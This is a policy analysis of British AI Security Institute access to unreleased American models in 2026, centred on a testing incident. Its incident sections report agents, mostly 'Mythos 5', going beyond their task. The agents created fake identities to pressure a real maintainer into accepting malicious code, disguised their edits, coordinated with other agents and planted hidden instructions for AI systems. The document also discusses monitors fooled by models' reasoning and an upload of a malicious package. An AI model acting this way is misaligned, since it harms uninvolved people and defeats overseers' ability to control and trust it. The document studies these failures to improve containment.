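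The two governments could agree in advance on which officials may test and what they may see. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in October Virkkunen pledged to keep seeking an international agreement on AI security despite American resistance. A developer in this position would still need the American licence, so an agreement without the United States would not help it.

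## July to October 2026: the security incident at the UK institute

While the EU was waiting for access to Mythos 5, AISI was running the model in hacking tests with the developer's filters switched off. On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. The agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code.

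AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August, every run had ended within an hour of the alert. But the unauthorised activity had begun on 25 July, so agents had been acting against outsiders for up to three days before anyone at AISI noticed.

### What the agents did

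AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one, and ran seven models on them 122 times in total. In 10 runs, an agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 runs to Mythos 5.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised action | Unauthorised actions |
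|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went beyond its task in about a fifth of its runs, but this isn't a reliable rate because the runs affected each other. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found the messages and used them. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's long effort.

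That agent tried to get malicious code into software that the public uses. It researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent messages and files to real people and tried to plant hidden instructions for other AI systems.

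The maintainer rejected the code, and a suspicious member of the public opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. AISI found that no real-world harm resulted, though some actions had a limited effect. It acknowledged that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided because people were careful.

The agents could reach the internet from inside their sandbox because AISI had given them access so that they could download tools. No agent tried to break out of its sandbox, and no weights were stolen.

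### AISI's part in the failure

AISI named several weaknesses in its own set-up. It had not told the agents to leave outsiders alone, and nobody was monitoring the tests as they ran. The alarm came from general security monitoring. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go beyond the intended task to solve the challenge. The prompt can't be the whole explanation, because agents behaved the same way in some runs where they had everything they needed.

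AISI had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models, and it admitted that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough. Two disclosures on 21 July, four days before the first unauthorised action, had given it new reasons to do so. AISI published its finding of cheating in all its hacking evaluations, and OpenAI disclosed that its models, including an unreleased one, had caused the break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *When AI Becomes the Threat Actor* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, notes that OpenAI had been testing those models without their usual safeguards too.

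### Replaying the attack in a simulation

AISI and Anthropic published separate investigations on 23 October. AISI's report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), recreated the moment just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code.

An agent that works for hours produces more text than a model can process at once, so the software periodically replaces the record with a summary. The researchers edited this summary, first removing wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated, then adding up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. In one set of trials, they let the model resume its task while a simulator generated the result of each command, so that nothing reached the real internet. In another, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and the limits of the task.

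With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. But when it resumed the task, it continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. After the researchers added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. They counted preparing an attack as continuing it. An operator would normally put such a rule in the model's instructions, where it might work better.

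Järviniemi and colleagues think Mythos 5 engaged in a form of motivated reasoning, reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to finish the task. When asked whether the maintainer was real, it often answered no because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. It sometimes cited the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial. The researchers catalogued 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. They suspect that training favoured finishing tasks, but they lacked the information about Anthropic's training needed to check this.

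They then built 100 other simulated hacking challenges to find out whether the behaviour was more general. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task.

| Model | Developer | Attempts at delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% |
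| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% |

The low figures are less reassuring than they look, because the newer Anthropic models often suspected that AISI was testing whether they would behave, though Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.5 never delivered an attack, but when it stopped, its reasoning was mostly about practical obstacles rather than harm to outsiders. Opus 4.8 ran out of space for text in 153 of its 200 runs and might have gone further with more space.

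GPT-6 Astra's figure is hard to interpret for a different reason. In 89 per cent of runs, its reasoning included a correct statement that the results of its commands were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet, although the attacks were still outside its assigned task.

### Two failures with different remedies

The incident resulted from two failures. The test environment let agents reach strangers while nobody was watching, and Mythos 5 attacked those strangers. AISI could have prevented the incident with a closed network, but this would not have changed the model's tendency to attack. Anthropic can train a better-behaved model, but AISI would still need to contain the next model it tests.

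The simulations make it hard to blame the faulty prompts alone, since Mythos 5 continued after the researchers had corrected the false information in its summary. The simulations don't excuse AISI either. AISI (2026) wrote in a summary of the investigation that test environments have to prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected".

Anthropic divided responsibility in much the same way. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed AISI's incident and Anthropic's own to a failure of operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

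### AISI's new security

AISI paused its riskiest hacking tests after the incident and promised three changes before it resumed them. On 1 October the AI Security Institute announced that it had made all three:

- **Internet access.** Staff must now justify giving an agent internet access, and finer controls limit what it can reach.
- **Monitoring.** New monitoring follows each test as it runs and can flag or block actions outside the task.
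- **Test design.** Staff assume that a capable model may exceed its task, and limit in advance what it could do. They also check that the intended solution works.

The institute called this the first phase of the work. It could resume most, but not all, of its testing, and three weeks later it was still expanding its security, sandboxing and monitoring. It was also checking past evaluations for similar behaviour it might have missed. By early August it had scanned around 40,000 old transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

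The pause lasted about two months, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra during it. AISI still published an evaluation of Astra in late September, using simulations. But simulations are a poor test of a model that usually recognises them, so an institute that can't safely run realistic tests is less useful to everyone.

In September, after the incident, Anthropic refused to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release, but the timing doesn't show that the incident was the reason. By the October investigation, AISI was running Mythos 5.1 with the model's hacking filters off and could read the model's full reasoning.

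### Incidents at American developers

American companies had similar failures that summer, some with worse consequences. In the four incidents Anthropic had disclosed by September, its models got into other organisations' real systems. An evaluation partner had told the models they had no internet access, but had left it open by mistake.

In one incident, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, and 15 systems installed it. The model then used credentials leaked by one of those systems to get into a security company's database. In another incident, Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for its fictional target because their names were similar. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.

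Anthropic had disclosed three of the incidents on 30 July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed the fourth, which dated from January. Anthropic found it in August while collecting transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. AISI noticed its own incident in three days, compared with seven months for Anthropic's fourth, although it had help from an alarm that an agent set off by using Tor.

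Järviniemi and colleagues also cite incidents with models from Google and Meta. In *Addressing Recent Incidents*, the security company Irregular writes about failures in its own testing and calls for urgent discussion of standards for internet access in pre-release tests.

A developer could reasonably have refused AISI access in August because the institute's containment was weak, but it would have been inconsistent to keep sending models to private contractors with the same weakness. AISI's failure was worse in one respect, because it had deliberately allowed internet access, whereas Anthropic's partner had made a mistake. But the failure was also easier to correct, since AISI could change its policy without having to find a hidden fault.

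### Containment and reporting as conditions of access

Keeping the weights on the developer's servers does not prevent this kind of incident. An agent's commands run on the tester's computers, so an attack can start in London even if the weights stay in the United States. Giving the institute only query access protects the model from theft, but the developer still depends on the institute to prevent attacks on others.

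The developer should therefore check the institute's test environment before providing a version without filters. Anthropic now sets requirements that outside partners must meet before they run such versions of its unreleased models. For an allied institute, the agreement should specify what an agent can reach, who monitors it and who can stop it at any hour. These are fairly ordinary security questions, and the ally's own cyber agency could certify the answers.

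The monitoring must not rely too heavily on the model's explanations. Anthropic tested new monitors that review a model's written reasoning after a run, and found that they would have missed its own Mythos 5 incident because the reasoning led them to conclude that the environment was simulated. Anthropic's new live monitors, which can block actions, caught such behaviour reliably. AISI's alarm also came from something the agent did, not from anything it wrote. If the developer keeps no logs of the test, as Britain arranged in 2023, only the institute can do this monitoring.

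When something goes wrong, the institute should tell the developer within hours, because the same model may be running in other tests or at customers' sites. The developer should warn its testers just as quickly. OpenAI made a public disclosure on 21 July, but a direct warning to every institute testing its models, with advice to close internet access, might have prompted AISI to act before 25 July.

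The agreement should also settle who may read the transcripts, which can include strangers' names. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read them in full and a larger group could read redacted versions. If an institute settles such terms before testing starts, it won't have to negotiate them during an investigation.

### Who would have paid

The Record reported that the summer's incidents had raised questions about liability. AISI's case did not settle those questions because the institute found no harm.

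If the maintainer had accepted the code and a company in Canada had lost its customers' data, the company could have blamed AISI for allowing internet access and switching off the filters. It could also have blamed Anthropic for training the model and letting AISI switch them off. Suing AISI might have been difficult, because foreign governments have broad immunity in many countries' courts. Anthropic would then have been easier to sue, even if AISI was mostly at fault.

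A contract between the developer and the institute can't take away the Canadian company's rights, but it can set how the two share the cost. It would be sensible for the institute to pay if it had not maintained the agreed containment, and for the developer to pay if it had known of a dangerous tendency and not disclosed it. The institute's government would have to guarantee the institute's share, because a successful attack on widely used software could cost far more than AISI's annual budget.

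### Whether disclosure is a reason to trust AISI

Country News described the safeguards around testing AI agents as lax, and AISI's own account shows that this was fair. The strongest point in AISI's defence is that it published details of the incident, including its own mistakes, within a week. A developer deciding whether to share a model needs to know that its partner will report problems.

AISI had to contact GitHub and the people its agents had targeted, so the story might well have come out anyway, which makes publication weaker evidence of candour. But AISI also voluntarily disclosed the faulty prompts and the decision to leave internet access open as models improved, both of which outsiders would have struggled to discover. It also gave METR the transcripts for an independent review.

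Moving quickly made Anthropic's first assessment less reliable. On 30 July the company described its incidents as closer to operational failures, but in September it concluded that it had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. AISI's first report was more cautious and left open whether the agent knew it was acting in the real world.

A developer would still have to test AISI's new containment to establish that it works. But it should be at least as wary of an institute that has never reported an incident, because that institute may have no monitoring to detect one.

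## September to December 2026: the United States halts and restores British testing

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, alongside Fable 5.1, without letting AISI test it first. The Financial Times reported the exclusion about a week later. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, which relays the newspaper's account, says that comparable American organisations did get access and that no developer had previously kept a major model from AISI until launch.

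That last claim is true only of recent years. In spring 2024 Anthropic launched Claude 3 without a British test, and Politico reported that OpenAI and Meta hadn't shared models either. But those companies had been slow to start sharing, whereas by September 2026 AISI had tested Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 before release and had reason to expect the next version.

Anthropic's announcement confirms part of the story. As Stan reports, it described Mythos 5.1 as "only available to a set of U.S. organizations", which excluded every foreign organisation. The company said it was working with the American government to admit more partners, including international ones, "as quickly as possible". It did not publicly explain why a government tester had to wait along with everyone else.

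AISI could not have run all its tests on the model anyway, because its riskiest hacking tests were on hold until 1 October. But it had tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it on 3 September, so the hold did not rule out a useful evaluation. AISI could also have studied Fable 5.1, which may share its weights with Mythos 5.1, as the previous Fable and Mythos models did. But Fable's filters would have interfered with the hacking tests, and a tester who jailbreaks a model to get past its filters can't be sure whether a poor result comes from the model or from the jailbreak.

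British officials were more alarmed in private than in public. According to the Financial Times, they feared a protectionist turn among American AI companies and thought Anthropic was falling into line with the Trump administration. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described a fear that Washington alone would end up reviewing frontier models. In public, the Cabinet Office said only that AISI continued to work closely with its partners, "including Anthropic", and pointed to the test of Astra. Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, raised the matter in the House of Commons. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI.

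At that point the exclusion could still have been a single decision by one company. TNW suggested waiting to see what happened at the next launch.

### The request to withhold new models

The next launches came on 22 September, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. The same day, Burnham met President Trump at the United Nations in New York. Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share new models with AISI until the American government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity.

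There is fairly good evidence that this request was made. Politico's sources were unnamed, but they included a senior administration official who defended the request, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. According to Stan, Anthropic would not discuss the matter with Politico, OpenAI gave Bloomberg no comment, and the White House did not answer either publication. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had answered the trade publication ITPro when Kelly wrote about the request there.

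The details are much less certain, because the press accounts don't reproduce the request or give its date. Butcher writes that a White House order prompted Anthropic to restrict Mythos 5.1. If so, the order must have reached Anthropic by 1 September, more than three weeks before the public heard of it. That is plausible, since Anthropic mentioned coordination with the government in its announcement. But Anthropic may have acted first, and officials may have later asked for the same treatment of other models.

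Politico and Bloomberg described a request, whereas Butcher called it an order. The difference may not have mattered much to Anthropic, because in June the Commerce Department had forced it to take two models off the market within hours. Politico reported that Anthropic appeared to have complied so far. There is less evidence about whether OpenAI complied, and it had let AISI test Astra only weeks earlier.

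Kelly interprets the request as covering the three models of 22 September, and counts this as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model. But customers could already use those models when Politico's story appeared, so AISI could also test them as a customer. It had lost the chance to report a problem before the launch, and probably the chance to work with versions with fewer safeguards.

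### The stated reason

The administration official told Politico that the United States wanted to secure its own systems before partners saw a new model. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, gives the same reason.

There is a decent argument for delaying foreign partners' access for use when a model is very good at hacking. If American agencies and companies get it first, they can find and repair flaws before anyone else has the means to find them. Each additional partner could misuse the model or have a login stolen, and access for use might let hundreds of people at foreign banks and utilities work with the model.

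The argument is weaker when applied to AISI. Its hacking tests mostly take place on simulated networks, and a small group of testers sending queries to Anthropic's servers adds little to the danger American systems face. American defenders also would not have to stop work while the British tested. The two governments would compete for the developer's staff time, which is a real but modest problem near a launch.

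AISI's former chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, gave another reason to doubt that excluding British testers would do much to protect the models. According to Butcher, he told the Guardian in October that AI companies' security would not stop a hostile state from stealing their models. If he is right, most of the risk remains at the companies, regardless of who else has access.

The official objected publicly that the developers were American, and AISI had no answer to this. The official did not publicly cite AISI's July security incident, which would have been a more specific objection and one AISI could have answered by showing the White House its new containment.

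### Whether this was policy for every new model

The official also told Politico that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If that means Britain never tested a new model before release, it is hard to reconcile with AISI's record in 2026.

| Model | Released | Did AISI test it before release? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | April | Yes | AISI's published results |
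| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Yes | A minister's statement in the House of Lords |
| Mythos 5.1 | 1 September | No | Financial Times report; AISI's director acknowledged the lack of access |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3 September | Yes | Cabinet Office statement |
| Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | 22 September | Reportedly not | Kelly's reading of Politico's report |

In May, Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, told MPs that AISI had "engaged with" all the frontier companies before deployment, including on Mythos, according to Parallel Parliament's *Oral Answers to Questions Debate* (2026). This could mean only that they met. The Lords statement of 16 June is stronger evidence. In it, a minister said that AISI had access to both Mythos and Fable before their release and used it to identify risks in advance, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence: National Security Implications*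 (2026).

The official's claim could still be true in a narrower sense if the policy was that American testers had to finish first, and they finished with Fable 5 and Astra early enough for AISI to test those models before launch. CEPA noted that both governments had reviewed Fable 5, but the order of the reviews isn't public. The two institutes tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 at about the same time in 2024, but that was under President Biden, so those tests don't settle whether the official was right.

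The policy's start date is also unclear. The executive order that provided for an American preview dates from 2 June, and the White House did not finish its testing framework until August. "Every new frontier model" may therefore have meant only the handful released over a few weeks. CBS News reported in September that the framework was still unpublished, so outsiders could not check the official's claim against it.

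AISI tested Astra before its release but did not get to test Mythos 5.1, which came out two days earlier. The most likely explanation is that the American-first rule was recent and officials had not yet applied it evenly. Alternatively, American reviewers might have finished with Astra sooner, or Mythos 5.1 might have crossed the classified threshold for hacking ability while Astra did not. AISI needs to know which explanation is right to plan its next test, but even the British government may not know.

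### The reversal in October

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had withdrawn the request. *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), Reuters' summary in The Straits Times, says American developers could now give Britain early access without going against the White House. Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately reply to Reuters' requests for comment.

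The public evidence for the reversal is therefore weaker than the evidence for the request, which officials from both countries had confirmed anonymously. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) says that access returned after 17 days, but it cites the Telegraph, so it is not independent confirmation. The 17 days are also measured from Politico's story to the Telegraph's. If the White House had already asked Anthropic to withhold Mythos 5.1 by 1 September, the halt lasted at least 40 days.

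Butcher, who also summarises the Telegraph, writes that Britain regained access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Politico's report named only Anthropic and OpenAI. Either the request had gone to more companies than Politico knew, or the Telegraph was listing the leading developers that work with AISI.

The Telegraph credited the reversal to lobbying by Narayan. British lobbying for an exemption from the export controls had failed in June, but Britain now had an easier case to make because the request concerned one institute with a record of testing alongside the Americans, whereas the June controls covered every foreign user. The White House may also have been changing its mind about safety in general. Two days before the Telegraph's story, Trump's new AI task force had said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. Reuters saw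 the reversal as a sign of a softer American position on international safety work.

On the day of the Telegraph's report, Narayan was preparing a speech in which he would say that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, so Britain doesn't seem to have regained access by keeping quiet. Whether the White House attached any other conditions is unknown.

The reports also leave it unclear exactly what the White House had withdrawn. Developers were to withhold new models until the American government had tested them, according to Politico, or until release, according to Reuters' summary of the Telegraph. AISI might now be free to test at the same time as the Americans, or it might still have to wait for them to finish. If it has to wait and they finish a week before launch, a British test that needs three weeks would be allowed but would end too late to influence the release.

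### AISI's access after the reversal

AISI's investigation of Mythos 5, published on 23 October, is the clearest sign that it regained at least some access. By then AISI was running Mythos 5.1 with its hacking filters off and could read the model's full reasoning. This access was fairly deep but came after the release, and American partners had been able to use the model for up to seven weeks. The investigation doesn't show whether AISI received Mythos 5.1 before or after 11 October.

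AISI's findings were also good news for Anthropic, since Mythos 5.1 tried to attack outsiders far less often than Mythos 5 in the simulations. Independent evidence of that improvement would have been more useful before the launch, to Anthropic and to the partners deciding whether to use the model. The evidence would have come with a caveat, since AISI found that newer Anthropic models often suspected they were being tested.

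For later models, such as Claude Mythos 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4, the October reports establish only that developers had permission to share with AISI. They can't establish that any developer did so. A developer's system card or a publication by AISI could settle the matter for each model, but a bare statement that AISI had tested it would not be enough. It would also need to give:

- the dates of the test, and whether American reviewers had finished by then
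- the version that AISI tested, and how it differed from the one released
- whether the filters were on, and whether AISI could read the model's reasoning or train it further

Without the dates, readers can't tell whether testers examined a model for three weeks or only had access for a weekend. The version also matters. For example, Glasswing partners used a stronger version of Mythos Preview than the one in AISI's first report.

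The British government could publish some of this itself. Parallel Parliament records that in January Narayan declined to say which developers had given AISI early access, citing commercial and security sensitivities. Yet in September the Cabinet Office readily confirmed that AISI had tested Astra before release, when this helped to show that the institute still had partners, so commercial secrecy doesn't always prevent an answer. After every major launch, the government could say whether AISI had tested the model before release, even when the answer is embarrassing.

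### AISI's letter of 29 November

De Zoete and his fellow director, Nate Burnikell, wrote to Burnham on 29 November, and the government published their letter the next day as *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Burnham read two passages aloud to a parliamentary committee. Byrne (2026) reproduces the exchange in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*.

In the first passage, the directors wrote that AI companies were using AI to build their next models and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go, including whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without human involvement. In the second, they wrote that on the current course AI's capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", though they were again highly uncertain. The Straits Times' *Britain’s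 Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) adds that the institute saw "significant limitations" in current safety methods and no reliable proof that these methods would work for more powerful systems.

Neither passage Burnham read mentions AISI's access to models or the September halt, but the directors' concern affects what kind of access would be useful. If a company uses an unreleased model to help build the next one, the model is doing consequential work long before its launch. A tester who arrives shortly before release sees the finished product and very little of how the company made it. To check the directors' concern directly, AISI would need to see models while companies are using them internally, and to know what work the companies give them. This would go well beyond the access Britain regained in October.

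Burnham sought international support at the hearing for keeping humans in control of AI, as the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) describes. Liam Byrne, an MP who questioned him, complained that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence on how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic was not there to respond, and a company can have good security reasons for redaction. Still, if Byrne's description is fair, an outside evaluator can get access to a developer's work but be unable to tell the public much of what it learned.

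Burnham replied that he had been talking directly to the leading developers, including Anthropic, and that some people in the industry wanted governments to step in because they feared development was accelerating without enough safeguards. The British government's good relations with the companies had not been enough for AISI to keep its access in September.

### Depending on one government's goodwill

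Until September, AISI needed only the developer's consent to test an American model. Since then it has also needed the White House not to object, and British law gives it no power over either. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research group, had identified the problem of relying on developers' consent in July and called for a regulator that could compel them to provide models for testing, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026).

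Such a law would help Britain deal with a reluctant company much more than with a reluctant White House. If Britain demanded access to a model and the United States prohibited it, the developer would probably obey the United States, as it would if the European Commission made the demand. Britain could threaten to keep the model off its market, but that market is smaller than the EU's.

According to Westminster Brief, the minister who spoke in the Lords in June said that the government was investing £1.6 billion in Britain's own AI capabilities, with £500 million for British AI firms and £1.1 billion for hardware. This might reduce Britain's dependence on American models over time, but it doesn't let AISI examine the next model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

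AISI's technical ties with its American counterpart also protected it less than they once might have. Staff at the two institutes had tested models in parallel and compared methods since 2024, but the September request came from a White House office. By November, according to PBS News, the American centre's informal reporting to the White House had raised concerns about the centre's independence. American testers who know how useful AISI is may therefore have no say in whether it gets a model.

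Because access depends on goodwill, unrelated quarrels can affect it. After Britain's exclusion from Mythos 5.1, an American lawyer wrote on X that Britain might get American software earlier if it were not "the global leader in censorship", TNW reports. He was speaking for himself, and the White House official gave a different reason for the exclusion. But without published criteria for foreign testing, Britain can't cite a rule that excludes its online speech laws from consideration.

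Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argued in September that any national AI strategy relying on AISI beyond the next two years was "unserious". The White House's reversal in October, after a few weeks, is some evidence against him, but not strong evidence, since the same office could make the same request before the next launch.

Britain's best protection is probably that American developers and officials want its findings. Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, said that AISI had more overall capacity than the American centre. Cavanaugh and Camilleri note that several other national institutes and independent evaluators, some of them in the United States, use AISI's open-source testing software, Inspect. But this gives Britain little leverage over a short halt, because the American government can do without British findings for a few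 weeks, while AISI can permanently lose the chance to test a model before its release.

Most allies have even less to bargain with, and some depend on AISI. Australia agreed in May to share research findings with AISI, and might hope to learn about American models through that agreement. If the United States stops AISI from testing a model, Australia gets no British findings about it before launch, even though nobody has asked the developer to withhold anything from Australia.

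## Arguments over sharing and proposals for lasting terms

Britain regained permission to test unreleased American models in October 2026, but the White House could ask developers to withhold them again before the next launch. Several people have proposed more lasting terms. The right terms depend on why an ally should see an unreleased model, and some of the usual reasons justify less access than their advocates think.

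### Reasons to share

A developer that tests its own model has a commercial interest in the result. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs, lists the lack of independent verification of companies' safety claims among ten gaps in British policy. CAISI, the American centre, no longer publishes its research, which weakens any American argument that it already checks those claims and that a British test adds little. RUSI warns that governments may come to prize early access as a mark of exclusivity, although tests before release can't establish how useful a model will be in a real operation. An ally therefore also needs access after release.

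AISI also has expertise that the American government may lack. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests. Washington might get this expertise without sending the model abroad, by hosting British staff or by asking AISI for its tests and running them at CAISI. This would work better for a fixed set of questions than for attacks on safeguards. Britain would also probably not lend its best people for long if it learned nothing in return.

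Allies also face the same attacks. On 30 November, according to Byrne, Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber-attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. Part of that rise may come from victims getting better at recognising AI, but the Prime Minister's Office also reported that a recent attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, appeared to involve AI tools.

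This argument is strong for defending British computers but weaker for testing unreleased models. The attackers presumably used models they could already get, and defenders would gain more from access to models for their own use, or from getting software patches quickly, than from testing. Testing mainly gives defenders a few weeks' warning of what attackers may soon be able to do.

Chatham House argues that restricting access for allies and foreign institutes "does not improve US readiness for an AI-enabled global crisis", such as a financial crash, because it weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need to respond together. RUSI expects restrictions to push Europe towards building its own models and poorer countries towards Chinese open-weight ones. It notes that British companies, including the arms maker BAE Systems, have announced plans for a sovereign frontier model, and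 that Singapore's national programme builds on Alibaba's Qwen.

American restrictions explain only part of this. Chile's president announced Latam-GPT, a Latin American model, in February, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos. A country is also unlikely to build a supercomputer because AISI had to wait a few weeks. Losing a model overnight, as every foreign customer did in June, is a much better reason to build one. But a government whose testers are denied access will reasonably wonder whether its banks will be denied access too.

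### Reasons to hold back

Defenders of letting the US review models first have said little in public. Stan quotes the White House's reason as "Because they're American companies". This argument is stronger than it sounds, because Americans will blame their own government if an American model causes a disaster, and the Bletchley statement made each government responsible for seeing that models developed in its own country are tested. These are good reasons for Washington always to be able to test American models, but they don't explain why Britain should have to wait for the result.

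The more practical reason, according to Deccan Chronicle, is that the White House wanted to secure American systems before partners saw the models. This covers two worries. One is theft, which Howard Lutnick's letter of 26 June called "diversion risks". With query access, that mostly means someone could steal a tester's login and use the model for a while.

Chatham House says that tighter restrictions on valuable technology won't fully prevent its spread. That is probably true, but a delay of a few months can still be useful because it gives defenders time to repair their software.

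The other worry is that partners themselves will learn about flaws in American software. AISI works with the defensive arm of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency. If a British test revealed an unknown flaw in an American product, GCHQ could learn of it before the manufacturer did. American officials are unlikely to voice this worry about Britain publicly.

Allies have the same worry about Washington. According to Chatham House, Anthropic engineers reportedly help the National Security Agency use Mythos in cyber operations against adversaries. An agreement could reduce the risk on both sides by confining tests to simulated networks and requiring testers to report any new flaw to the manufacturer within days. The agreement couldn't stop a determined spy agency, but an ally caught breaking it would lose access to the models and a good deal of trust.

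Nick Clegg objected to the delay in 2024, saying that Meta could not jump through hoops in every jurisdiction. If ten institutes each tested a model for 14 days, one after another, they would add 140 days to a launch. Testing at the same time would add only 14 days, but the developer would have to support ten teams at once. RUSI thinks developers would also gain from a common standard, because a company that negotiates separately with each government is easier to pressure.

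The hardest objection to answer is that sharing sets a precedent, a concern the companies already had when they refused Britain the weights in 2023. A developer that shares a model with Britain needs a reason to refuse a less trusted state that is also a large customer. RUSI recommends published criteria for who counts as a trusted partner. These would make refusals easier to defend, but a state that met every criterion could then insist on access. A developer would want criteria that are hard to meet through paperwork alone, such as several years of published tests.

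### A 30-day American review and a 14-day British test

Suppose a developer has a model ready for outside testing on day 0. The American government takes the full 30 days that the June executive order allows, and AISI needs 14 days for its own tests.

| Arrangement | British test | Release | American head start |
|---|---|---|---|
| In turn, and the developer waits for both | Days 30 to 44 | Day 44 | 30 days |
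| In turn, but the developer waits only for the Americans | None before release | Day 30 | 30 days |
| At the same time | Days 0 to 14 | Day 30 | None |
| Staggered, with a week left for repairs | Days 9 to 23 | Day 30 | 9 days |

Testing in sequence lengthens the wait from 30 days to 44, and a competitor might release its own model in those two weeks. A developer under that pressure will be tempted to launch on day 30, which would leave AISI testing a model that customers already have. Even a launch on day 44 would leave no time to act on AISI's findings, and a week for repairs would push the release to day 51.

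Parallel testing adds no days, but it reduces secrecy because British testers see the model while American agencies are still using it to look for flaws in their own systems. Staggering the tests is a compromise. Testing takes 14 days and repairs take a week, so within the 30 days AISI can start as late as day 9 and still report in time for the developer to act. The Americans would then have nine days alone with the model.

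Whether nine days is enough depends on what Washington means by securing American systems. Much of the American patching begins only on day 30, when the government's preview ends and trusted partners, such as the companies that run power grids and banks, can start using the model to find and repair flaws. If AISI had to wait until that patching was finished, it could easily still be without the model at launch.

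The 30-day period doesn't seem to be based on any measurement of how long patching takes. Chatham House reports that lobbying reduced it from the 90 days originally in the order. RUSI asks whether 30 days is the minimum a cyber review needs or "simply the period that proved negotiable". With a 90-day review, sequential testing would have meant a release on day 104.

### Seven possible arrangements

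The table compares arrangements that could replace the current reliance on goodwill. Several have no published detailed terms, so the entries on security costs and disputes describe how those arrangements would probably work.

| Arrangement | Who decides | What allies get | Who bears the security cost | What happens in a dispute | Backing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| American review first, allies after a fixed delay | White House and developer | The model, later | Developer and ally | Ally lobbies Washington | White House sought first review in September; the fixed delay is an option |
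| Joint testing at the same time | Developer and the institutes | The model and shared methods | Each institute, for its own systems | Developer can end access | Option; American and British institutes did this in 2024 |
| Results without the model | The institute that tested it, within its contract | Findings | Mainly that institute | Ally can't repeat the test | British government |
| Standing export authorisation for named institutes | US Commerce Department | Legal permission, but no right to a model | Named institute and developer | Department can suspend it | Option |
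| G7 scheme of trusted partners | Probably Washington and developers | Early access, for testing or use | Each partner | Unknown | Discussed in June; sponsor not publicly clear |
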